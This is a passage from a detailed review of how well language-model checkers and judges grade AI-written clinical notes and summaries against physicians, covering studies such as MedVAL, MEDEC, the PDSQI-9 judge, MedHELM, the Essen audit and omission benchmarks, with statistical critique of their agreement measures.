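The comparison gave the expert an advantage, so a p-value below 0.001 is surprising. Krippendorff's alpha for the physicians' judgments of safe versus unsafe was 0.754. If the 90 outputs had the same share of safe ones as the full set, two physicians agreed on about 88% of them, and one physician would match a consensus that included their own vote about 94% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set was 84%. It would probably do somewhat better against a consensus than against one physician's grade, but it would still need a large improvement to match the expert. With 90 items and a five-point margin, a p-value that low requires GPT-4o to beat the expert by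 several points.

This calculation is only a rough guide because it uses accuracy, whereas the test used F1. The 90 outputs may also have been unusually easy for GPT-4o to grade. The two F1 scores and the confidence interval for their difference would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them. Without them, the claim is weak evidence that GPT-4o grades as well as a physician.

The margin of 0.05 is also hard to interpret. Each of the two middle levels would have only about 17 of the 90 items, so changing a few grades could move the average F1 by as much as the margin. Two checkers can also have the same F1 even if one misses more high-risk outputs, so it is difficult to say that a difference of 0.05 is clinically negligible.

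Aali and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and advise caution in interpreting the agreement figures. They explain that physicians' time was limited and that 15 examples of each kind at least cover every task.

They also reply to the objection that MedVAL may have learned to spot only its own style of planted error. Physicians helped design the planted errors and supplied all the test labels. The test set also includes natural errors, because about a quarter of its outputs were generated without an instruction to include errors, and the models often strayed from their instructions. Training also helped with three kinds of text that were not in the training set: simplified radiology impressions, Spanish translations and visit notes.

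These replies answer part of the objection by showing that the skill carries over to new kinds of document. But the errors in those three tasks were planted under the same instructions. A test on unmodified drafts would show whether the skill also carries over to errors that models make by accident.

### A jury of models against seven physicians

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger design. Its checker, MedFactEval, has a narrower task than MedVAL. Senior physicians first pick three key facts that a summary of a hospital stay must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then each check whether a draft summary includes each fact, and the majority verdict is the result.

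The team tested it on 30 patients from Stanford's general medical wards, which gave 90 key facts. Two systems, one based on GPT-4o and one on DeepSeek-R1, each wrote a summary for every patient. Seven physicians independently judged whether each fact was present in each summary, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

For the human benchmark, Grolleau and colleagues compared each physician with the other six and averaged the seven results, which avoids the main problem with MedVAL's sampled expert. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the jury's reference has seven votes while each physician's has six, which can tie. The team set the margin in advance at 0.10 in Cohen's kappa.

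| Summaries written by | Jury's kappa (95% interval) | Jury minus average physician (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o system | 0.81 (0.66 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.29) |
| DeepSeek-R1 system | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |

For the GPT-4o summaries, the whole interval is well above the −0.10 margin, so the jury clearly passes. The average physician's kappa there was only 0.67. For the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the interval extends just below −0.10. The paper reports non-inferiority with p < 0.001 for both, but the second interval implies a p-value of about 0.04, which passes a one-sided test at the usual 5% level but fails at the stricter 2.5% level that many drug trials use.

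This is reasonable evidence that the jury was about as good as one of these physicians at deciding whether a summary contained a given fact. It doesn't show whether the jury can find errors that nobody has listed, because the jury only checks for the facts it receives. The three facts for one patient may also be easier or harder as a group, so if the bootstrap resampled individual facts instead of patients, the intervals are too narrow.

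### Models and doctors on MEDEC

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that lets researchers compare models and doctors on errors whose location is known. It has 3,848 short clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. Most are scenarios from medical exam questions, into which annotators inserted a right or wrong answer. The other 488 are excerpts from real notes at University of Washington hospitals, and medical students altered half of them. Of the 925 texts in the test set, 51.3% contain an error.

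MEDEC provides no transcript or record to check the text against. The reader has to notice, for instance, that the symptoms suggest a different diagnosis from the one in the text. MEDEC therefore tests medical reasoning more than the ability to compare a draft with its source, and a good score is only indirect evidence of how well a checker would work on visit notes.

The table shows accuracy in deciding whether a text contains an error. The GPT-5 results come from *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026). The last row comes from *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its system, two copies of a model judge each text and a third settles disagreements.

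| Reader | Published | All texts | Exam scenarios | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | December 2024 | 79.6% | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | December 2024 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| o1-preview | December 2024 | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | February 2026 | 66.9% | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | February 2026 | 78.5% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
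| MedGuards with Doubao-1.5 | June 2026 | 77.0% | not given | not given |

The best model results fall between those of the two doctors, whose scores differ by eight points. With an optimised prompt, GPT-5 did slightly better than both doctors on the exam scenarios and worse than both on the hospital notes. MedGuards identified the faulty sentence more often than either doctor (71.6% against 65.9% and 66.8%). However, the comparison uses only two doctors, who labelled only 569 of the 925 texts. Because their scores differ so much, a model could be non-inferior to one and clearly worse than the other.

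The prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Myles and colleagues used a program to rewrite GPT-5's prompt repeatedly, with the exam scenarios as practice, and accuracy rose by almost 12 points. MedVAL training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MEDEC from 58.0% to 63.3%, which Aali and colleagues offer as evidence that the training generalises. But Ben Abacha and colleagues had already got 65.8% from GPT-4o with their own prompt and no training.

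Accuracy alone also doesn't reveal whether a checker flags too many correct texts. The published figures for o1-preview imply that it caught 95% of the errors but also flagged about 62% of the correct texts. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested for this problem using pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. A model gets credit only if it flags the faulty note and passes the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models they tested did worse than that. The models often located the error in the faulty note but also flagged the correct note.

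A model can raise its F1 by flagging notes indiscriminately. If it flags every note in an even mix of faulty and correct ones, it gets an F1 of 67% without judging both notes in any pair correctly. Zhang and Beheshti tested open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

All the models in the table are old, and newer ones may do much better. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests calculations in medical physics, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at least 147 of 150 errors planted in worksheets and wrongly flagged at most two of 150 correct worksheets. Scores on clinical notes will probably be lower, because a worksheet has a right answer that a model can recalculate, but whether a treatment suits a patient is often debatable.

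### When few notes are unsafe

About half the texts in MEDEC and 44% of those in MedVAL's test set are faulty. In a clinic where unsafe notes are rare, a larger share of the same checker's warnings would be false alarms, because most of the notes it checks would be sound.

If a share u of notes is unsafe, the probability that a flag is right is:

sensitivity × u / [sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)]

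The table applies this to GPT-4o after MedVAL training, with the labels corrected, so that sensitivity is 0.906 and specificity 0.792.

| Unsafe notes per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 444 (the test set) | 402 | 42 | 116 | 78% |
| 200 | 181 | 19 | 166 | 52% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 198 | 19% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 206 | 4% |

When 5% of notes are unsafe, about four in five flags are false alarms, and each false alarm takes up a clinician's time. The checker still provides useful information, because a flagged note is nearly four times as likely to be unsafe as an average note, and only five of the 757 notes it passes are unsafe.

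If the paper's labels are right, sensitivity is 0.792 and specificity is 0.906. The checker would then catch 40 of the 50 unsafe notes, miss 10 and raise 89 false alarms, so 31% of its flags would be right. Those labels fit the paper's accuracy figures only if about 55% of the test outputs were unsafe, in which case 91% of the flags on the test set were right. Under either reading, a much smaller share of flags would be right in a clinic than in the study.

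F1 also falls when fewer notes are unsafe. GPT-4o's F1 for the "unsafe" label is 0.84 on the test set, but the same checker's F1 would be 0.31 in a clinic where 5% of notes are unsafe. A margin of 0.05 in F1 therefore applies only to the study's mix of safe and unsafe texts. Separate margins for sensitivity and specificity would be easier to apply to a clinic.

Even these two measures can change outside the study. Nearly a fifth of the test outputs had low-risk errors. These outputs count as safe but are easy to mistake for unsafe ones, so a clinic with fewer of them would get fewer false alarms. But natural errors may be subtler than planted ones, so the checker could miss more of them. Before relying on a checker, a hospital can have clinicians grade a random sample of its own drafts to estimate u, and run the checker on the same drafts to see how often it flags the sound ones.

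## Scoring the quality of a whole document

A summary can be free of serious errors and still be hard to use, for example because a new diagnosis is hard to find among old test results. Testers measure this by scoring the whole document with a rubric, a list of qualities with a description of what earns each score. Hospitals and developers often use the scores to choose between products, so a checker that replaces clinicians needs to grade documents much as they would. Two studies from 2025 reported that LLM judges can do this about as well as clinicians, but a November 2026 audit from University Hospital Essen concluded that the judges it tested are not a safe substitute for experts.

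### The PDSQI-9

A team led by Emma Croxford at the University of Wisconsin, with members from Epic, introduced the best-known rubric for AI-written summaries in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). The PDSQI-9 adapts the PDQI-9, the older questionnaire for clinicians' own notes. Its nine items are whether the summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised (meaning that it draws the facts together into a clinical picture), and whether it contains stigmatising language. The last item is yes or no, and the others run from 1 to 5. This is the scale for accuracy, in shortened form:

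| Score | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Several major errors, with obvious fabrications or distorted facts |
| 2 | One major error, with an obvious fabrication or distortion |
| 3 | A statement from the notes in the wrong context, such as a diagnosis that is too specific |
| 4 | A statement that doesn't quite match the source or its timing, but is still factually right |
| 5 | Only statements that a reader can trace back to the notes |

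A summary that repeats a mistake in the notes loses no marks for accuracy, because the accuracy item measures faithfulness to the source. The average across items can hide a serious fault. A summary with one major fabrication that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 on the other seven items averages 4.6.

Seven physicians used the rubric in 779 evaluations of summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models, all from 2024 or earlier. To get a wide range of quality, the team told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries. Some items were hard to apply. The physicians had to judge whether there was anything to synthesise, and they all agreed for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

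### What the intraclass correlation measures

The usual measure of agreement on such scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents rather than from raters judging the same document differently. A value of 1 means the raters see exactly the same differences between documents, and a value near 0 means their scores are mostly noise.

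There are several versions. The studies here use ICC(3,k), which describes the average score of k raters:

ICC(3,k) = (B − E) / B

B is the mean square between documents, which is large when their average scores differ widely. E is the mean square that remains after allowing for those averages and for each rater's general leniency.

Because the formula removes differences in leniency, raters can get a perfect ICC without ever giving a summary the same score. Suppose physicians score four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge is always exactly one point higher, so E is zero and the ICC is 1.

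The ICC also rises with the spread of quality in the test set. Suppose two raters are equally precise in two tests, but the standard deviation of document quality in the second is half that in the first. An ICC of 0.80 in the first test would fall to 0.50 in the second. Adding deliberately bad summaries therefore raises the ICC even though the raters are no more precise.

Averaging raises it too. The table gives results for the PDSQI-9, with Krippendorff's alpha, which does count differences in leniency and describes individual raters.

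| Item | ICC, average of five physicians | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| All items pooled | 0.867 | 0.575 |

The ICC for one rater is ICC(3,k) / [k − (k − 1) × ICC(3,k)]. With five raters, an ICC(3,k) of 0.867 gives a one-rater ICC of 0.57, close to the alpha. So the panel's average is reliable, but one physician's scores are much less so, particularly for accuracy.

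The pooled figure is higher than the ICC for six of the eight items. Pooling treats each item's score as a separate case, so raters get credit for knowing that nearly every summary is comprehensible and that many are only moderately useful. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence of whether they can tell a good summary from a bad one.

### A judge that uses the physicians' rubric

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could apply the PDSQI-9. They reused the 200 summaries and the seven physicians' scores from the rubric study. Each summary covered three to five earlier visits by one patient. They used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing.

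The judge received the notes, the summary, the rubric and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. The team tried eight models and several ways of preparing them. Some judges got instructions without examples, and some also got up to five scored examples. Others were trained further on the physicians' scores, including a stage that trained the model to favor the panel's median score over a score one point higher. In a multi-agent version, several models exchanged responses about each summary before producing a score.

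The main result compares the median of the physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge.

| Judge | ICC (95% interval) | Alpha | Judge minus physicians: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 (0.772 to 0.854) | 0.677 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| o3-mini, instructions only | 0.803 (0.753 to 0.842) | 0.665 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| o3-mini, multi-agent | 0.768 (0.710 to 0.814) | 0.623 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
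| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 0.762 (0.703 to 0.810) | 0.613 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Mixtral 8×22B, instructions only | 0.733 (0.667 to 0.786) | 0.429 | 1 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.730 (0.663 to 0.784) | 0.574 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.332 (0.165 to 0.465) | 0.151 | 0 (−2 to 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.560 (0.451 to 0.648) | 0.350 | 0 (0 to 2) |

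The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025 that newer models have since surpassed. Mixtral and GPT-4o have almost identical ICCs, but the ICC doesn't reflect that Mixtral typically scored a point too high. Mixtral's alpha is much lower than GPT-4o's.

The 0.818 is not directly comparable with the physicians' 0.867, because the first describes an average of two sets of scores and the second an average of five. By the formula above, 0.818 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between the judge and the panel. If one physician's scores have a reliability of 0.57, they should correlate at about 0.7 with the average of four to six colleagues. By this rough calculation, o3-mini scored summaries about as well as one of the physicians. That is a good result, though it required taking the median of seven runs.

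The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because its width implies about 300 independent scores, but the test had only 40 summaries, each scored on eight scales.

Croxford and colleagues also added the judge to the panel as an eighth rater, and then had it replace each physician in turn. Neither change significantly altered the panel's ICC (p > 0.3). This is weak evidence, because if all seven physicians had scored every summary, replacing one of them with someone who scored at random would lower the ICC only from about 0.90 to about 0.83.

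The transfer test, which is more informative, used 31 lists of diagnoses that models had drawn up from progress notes in MIMIC-III, with a different rubric and no further training. The ICC for o3-mini was 0.710 (0.662 to 0.752), so its scoring ability carried over to another hospital's records. The judge also received the correct list of diagnoses, which made its task easier but would not exist for a new patient.

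### The MedHELM jury

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three models to score free-text answers in a large benchmark of medical tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rated accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings. To validate the jury's scores, 20 clinicians scored 56 of the texts, with at least two scoring each text.

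The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, against 0.43 between clinicians. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Nature Medicine version, 2026) describes this as beating clinician-clinician agreement. But the jury's interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the data cannot show which is higher. The comparison is also mismatched in the same way as VeriFact's, because it compares agreement with a group to agreement between pairs.

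The pooled figure hides opposite results for the two kinds of text.

| Texts | Jury | Clinicians with each other | ROUGE-L (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 answers to patients' questions | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.343 |
| 31 visit notes from ACI-Bench | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.445 |
| Combined | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.361 |

On visit notes, the jury did worse than both the clinicians and a score that only counts shared words. With 31 notes, the intervals are too wide to show that the jury is bad at judging notes, but the 0.47 is no evidence that it is good at it.

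The Nature Medicine version adds a test of whether the choice of judges affects the model ranking. Across seven combinations of three judges, the same models ranked highest and lowest on 12 of 13 datasets. This shows that the ranking is stable, but judges that share a bias would also produce a stable ranking.

### The Essen audit

Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight judges with between 24 and 235 billion parameters, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They used four sets of German documents that clinicians at the hospital had already assessed, and three formats:

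- In the scoring format, judges rated 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports and 97 summaries of nursing records, with adapted PDSQI-9 items.
- In the pairwise format, they chose between a human-written and a model-written discharge summary for each of 35 patients, on five criteria.
- In the pass-or-fail format, they looked for errors in sections of letters to cancer patients.

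The team then picked a well-performing judge for each format and worked out how the results would have changed if it had replaced the experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with example judgements in its prompt, gave a different score from the panel in 57.2% of cases (95% interval 48.5% to 64.8%). It would have changed the winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons (26.9% to 58.4%). In the letters, Qwen3-235B missed 10.2% of the major and critical errors (5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms.

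The 57.2% may be less serious than it sounds, because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. There is also no equivalent figure for a single expert. The average size of the errors can be compared with the experts' own. On the report summaries, the experts were on average 0.53 points from the panel's median, and every judge was significantly further away. On the nursing summaries, the experts' average error was 0.82 points, and most judges were statistically indistinguishable from them.

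The direction of the errors is more worrying, because a hospital that relied on gpt-oss-120b would think its summaries more accurate than its experts do. On the report summaries, the model scored accuracy an average of 0.66 points too high, succinctness 1.31 points too high, and thoroughness 0.48 points too low.

gpt-oss-120b did poorly on the pairwise comparisons. On clinical utility, it picked a different winner from the experts 54.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose that summary would have differed from them in only 15.4%, far less often than gpt-oss-120b did.

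### Position, authorship and expert consensus

One reason for the poor pairwise results is position bias. The team showed the judges every pair in both orders, and the judges changed their verdict when the order changed in 17% to 34% of cases. They generally favoured whichever summary came first. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, matched the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary was first and 30% when it was second. gpt-oss-120b matched them 50% and 48% of the time, respectively.

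Pakull and colleagues also interpret the reversals as a preference for model-written text, because the judges switched to the model's summary more often than to the human one. This seems mistaken, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the summaries swap positions has chosen the same position twice and each summary once. The reversals therefore show a preference for a position rather than for an author.

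The total votes are better evidence. Experts chose the model-written summary in 7.4% of comparisons and called 8.0% a tie, while gpt-oss-120b chose it in 33.7% and never declared a tie. The model still preferred the human text overall, but much less often than the experts did. Part of that gap may exist because the experts favoured a colleague's writing. They could probably recognise it, since one of the five criteria concerned which summary was human-written, and they agreed on that criterion more than on any other.

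Other studies disagree about how common this preference is. Genovese and colleagues describe an early judge, G-Eval with GPT-4, that rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even when human annotators preferred the human ones. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked a judge's verdicts on 37 pairs of diagnoses, one from a person and one from an AI system, and found no sign of favouritism. The judge made few mistakes, so the test could have missed a modest bias. Short diagnoses also give a model less opportunity to reward a familiar style than full summaries do.

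The audit reports that judges diverged most from the experts where the experts agreed most. This is partly because the measure compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores. If every expert gives a 4 and the judge gives a 5, the divergence is 1, the maximum. If half the experts had given a 5 instead, it would be only 0.31. Measured in points on the scale, the judges' errors were slightly smaller where experts agreed. Unanimous cases are still worth checking separately, because an error there is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

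### How both results can hold

The Wisconsin and Essen results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the effect of a judge's bias depends on the decision its scores are used for. In the earlier example with four summaries, the judge's ICC was 1 even though its score for every summary differed from the physicians'. It also ranked the summaries in the same order as the physicians, so it would be safe for choosing the best one. But if the hospital accepts only summaries that score at least 4, the physicians accept one and the judge accepts two.

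The real data fit this pattern. In the Wisconsin study, at least a quarter of o3-mini's scores were a point or more above the physicians', so replacing the physicians with o3-mini would also have changed many scores. In Essen, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts across all items was often high, at 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries. The weighted version of this measure counts a one-point difference on a five-point scale as about 94% agreement, so a judge that is often slightly wrong can still get a high agreement score.

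Pooling also explains part of the difference. The Wisconsin headline figure combines all the items, which can hide a judge being too generous on one and too harsh on another, as the Essen audit found. The Essen judges did worst when choosing between two summaries, a task the Wisconsin study didn't include. Many of the Wisconsin summaries also contained deliberate errors, which raised the ICC, whereas the Essen texts were generated without them.

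The studies differ in both language and models, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. Using open-weight models can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 is also open-weight and reached 0.762 in Wisconsin. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) provides a cleaner test of language because it reports results for the same model in two languages. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on about 96.1% of checklist items in English and 94.7% in Chinese. The drop is small, but a checklist item is much easier to judge than the quality of a German discharge summary.

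### Newer judges

These problems persisted with stronger models in tests up to September 2026. Most of those tests used answers to clinical questions or cases, so they are only indirect evidence about notes and summaries.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians as judges on five sets of cases. On one set, Claude agreed with the physicians 82% of the time, while the physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time. The three models gave the same answers to those cases average scores of 57%, 59% and 74%, so a developer could raise its product's score by 17 points by changing the judge.

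In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three models compared the same answers head to head. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which matters when a vendor uses one model both to write and to judge.

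Some newer judges are too strict. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested judges against physicians' verdicts on 6,853 criteria, and the share GPT-5 marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the physicians' share. The largest open models were too lenient, as gpt-oss-120b mostly was in Essen. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of experts marked 51.0% and 54.3%. GPT-5.1 and a small judge trained on physicians' verdicts still agreed on four of the top five models, so the bias affected absolute scores more than rankings.

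Results again differ by criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, a judge agreed with an ophthalmologist (kappa 0.79) and a trainee (0.75) on accuracy more than the two agreed with each other (0.66). On completeness, it agreed with them less (0.44 and 0.47) than they agreed with each other (0.57). *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* found that models trained on clinicians' grades did well on the actions for the general practitioner but less well on medication changes. An overall score would hide the weakness on medication changes, which are one of the riskiest parts of a discharge summary.

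### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should first ask for results on each criterion, including the average difference from clinicians as well as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The seller should also say whether the judge scores too high or too low, and give the same figures for a clinician left out of the panel. To interpret the ICC, the buyer needs to know how many raters it averages over and whether the test included deliberately bad documents.

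If the judge compares two texts, the seller should run every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. One simple precaution already in use is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders and to send the other pairs to a clinician. The test pairs should include human-written texts and texts from the judge's own model, to check whether the judge favours its own model's writing.

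The seller should also repeat the test with identical inputs. In Essen, pass-or-fail verdicts on the same section varied between runs about 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the model. The Wisconsin figure of 0.818 is for the median of seven runs, so a hospital that plans to run the judge once per document needs the single-run result.

Finally, the buyer should check whether the judge's scores lead to the same decision as the panel's. A hospital might plan to adopt a product only if at least 95% of its summaries score 4 or more for accuracy. It can fix that rule in advance and apply it to both sets of scores. Repeating the comparison with each left-out clinician's scores in place of the judge's shows how often an ordinary human reviewer would have changed the decision.

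## Testing whether a checker notices what is missing

A summary can score 5 for accuracy and still leave out the patient's drug allergy, because the accuracy item covers only what the summary contains. Checkers that verify one statement at a time have the same limit. If no sentence mentions the allergy, VeriFact has no claim about it to check, and every sentence can pass.

A checker can agree closely with clinicians and still miss omissions. When both label the statements in a note, the missing facts are not among the items labeled, so overlooking them does not lower the checker's score. Labeling whole notes can also hide the problem. Only 15.4% of notes in the scribe census had a verified omission, so a checker that never flagged one would still be right about the rest.

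Testing for omissions therefore requires notes that definitely lack a particular fact, and versions of the same notes that contain it. Fox and colleagues built a large set of these for a second study, which they released with the census in August 2026.

### Building notes with a known gap

Clinicians' reference notes could not serve as the complete versions, because they had errors and omissions of their own. Fox and colleagues used a language model to check 98 of them against their transcripts, and it found material discrepancies in every note, most often missing facts. The model was instructed not to penalise valid paraphrases, and it counted a discrepancy as material if it could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies and the 45 American notes averaged 7.1.

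The 100% figure partly reflects how strict the auditor was. Clinicians also kept the British notes terse, so they may have left out many of the "missing" facts on purpose. But even if half of the discrepancies were debatable, a checker scored against these notes could lose marks for flagging something the clinician forgot.

The team built its standard from the transcripts instead.

1. A model listed the facts that a note should record, using only the transcript. Three further model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and anything from outside the transcript.
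2. A model used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the clean version.
3. The team removed, added or altered one fact to make the flawed version.
4. Models checked that the edit had changed the intended fact and nothing else.

To test the first step, the team ran it on consultations that they had written themselves. The resulting lists included 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down.

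The finished set has 500 pairs, and the main tests used 495 of them, 293 with omissions and 202 with additions or alterations. The same clean note can appear in several pairs, so there are only 112 clean notes.

Removing a fact proved difficult because 32% of the facts in these notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every mention, 55 failed the final check, mostly because a trace survived or the note no longer read naturally. The team therefore also built pairs that deliberately left a trace, and graded each omission by what remained:

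- In 150 pairs, nothing of the fact remains.
- In 86 pairs, a fragment of the statement remains.
- In 57 pairs, a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note.

Two models also graded each fact's severity on the three levels from the census, and the lower grade counted when they disagreed. By this grading, 151 of the 293 omissions were critical. A written rubric seems to improve agreement between graders a great deal. Two models that graded facts without a rubric barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18), while the two that used one reached 0.66. The two pairs consisted of different models and graded different facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

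### Comparing two versions and judging one note

Fox and colleagues first tested eight versions of an LLM judge, all based on the same GPT model with its reasoning turned off. The versions differed in three ways. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it judged each note either once or eight times.

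The first measure, paired discrimination, compares the judge's scores for the two versions of a note:

paired discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed version scores lower + half the share of ties

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The best design scored the version with the omission lower than the other version in about 43% of pairs, the same in 41%, and higher in 16%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

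Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs.

| The judge's task and answer | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
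| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Even 0.63 overstates how useful the judge would be, because a clinic has no complete version of the note to compare with. A judge might score a complete note 9 and the same note without the allergy 8, but if it often gives other complete notes an 8, nobody can tell from an 8 that something is missing. The last two columns show the results when the judge sees one note at a time. The third design flags 42% of the notes with omissions, but it also flags 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues treat a false-alarm rate of up to 10% as usable, and within that limit none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones.

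This last result depends on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, one design flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely, which may have helped. Gemini was still much better at detecting added or altered content (0.96) than omissions (0.68).

The pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier build, but the gap is unlikely to be due to those pairs being easier. The gap widened slightly when the team counted only the newly built omissions, and the best GPT design also scored 0.83 on the planted errors in MEDEC.

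### Remedies that failed

Most of the obvious changes raised or lowered the judge's detections and false alarms together. Asking about completeness raised both, and asking for a score instead of yes or no lowered both. Judging each note eight times changed little.

Changing the prompt's wording improved detection in one case. Fox and colleagues' company uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that rule lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, still above the team's limit.

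The team also tried GEPA, a program that reads a judge's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the rewrites that score better. One selected prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations that GEPA used for selection. On 47 new consultations it scored 2.3 points lower than the original, so reporting only the first result would have been misleading.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped more, raising one design's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of 151 pairs. The main results therefore understate what the same model can do with more computation, although the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

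*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. The researchers gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. They also tested three models on copies with lines inserted instead. Those models found the added lines almost perfectly in poems and with an F1 of at least 86% in code changes.

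Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text in the input to the others, has no text to work with in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation, though a placeholder also reveals where text is missing.

Even these models, which are now well out of date, could sometimes identify what was missing. The best scored about 95% on number sequences, but none scored above 40% on code changes. Clinical notes are probably harder to check than any of these documents, because a note doesn't follow its transcript line by line.

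### Listing the facts first

Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones partly worked. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. Grolleau and colleagues' jury did well at the second step when physicians supplied the facts.

The idea goes back at least to *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), which introduced MED-OMIT, a measure that lists the facts in a medical conversation, checks whether the summary includes each one, and weights the missing facts by importance. According to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*, the weight depends on how much a fact changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This works better for symptoms than for allergies, which may not affect the diagnosis but can rule out a treatment.

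Fox and colleagues tested two forms of fact-by-fact checking. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One of the benchmark's notes omitted an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The pipeline handles such a fact as follows.

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the allergy as a fact, with a supporting quotation. It lists about 39 facts per consultation.
2. A second call confirms that the transcript supports the fact and grades its severity. The rubric makes a missing drug allergy critical.
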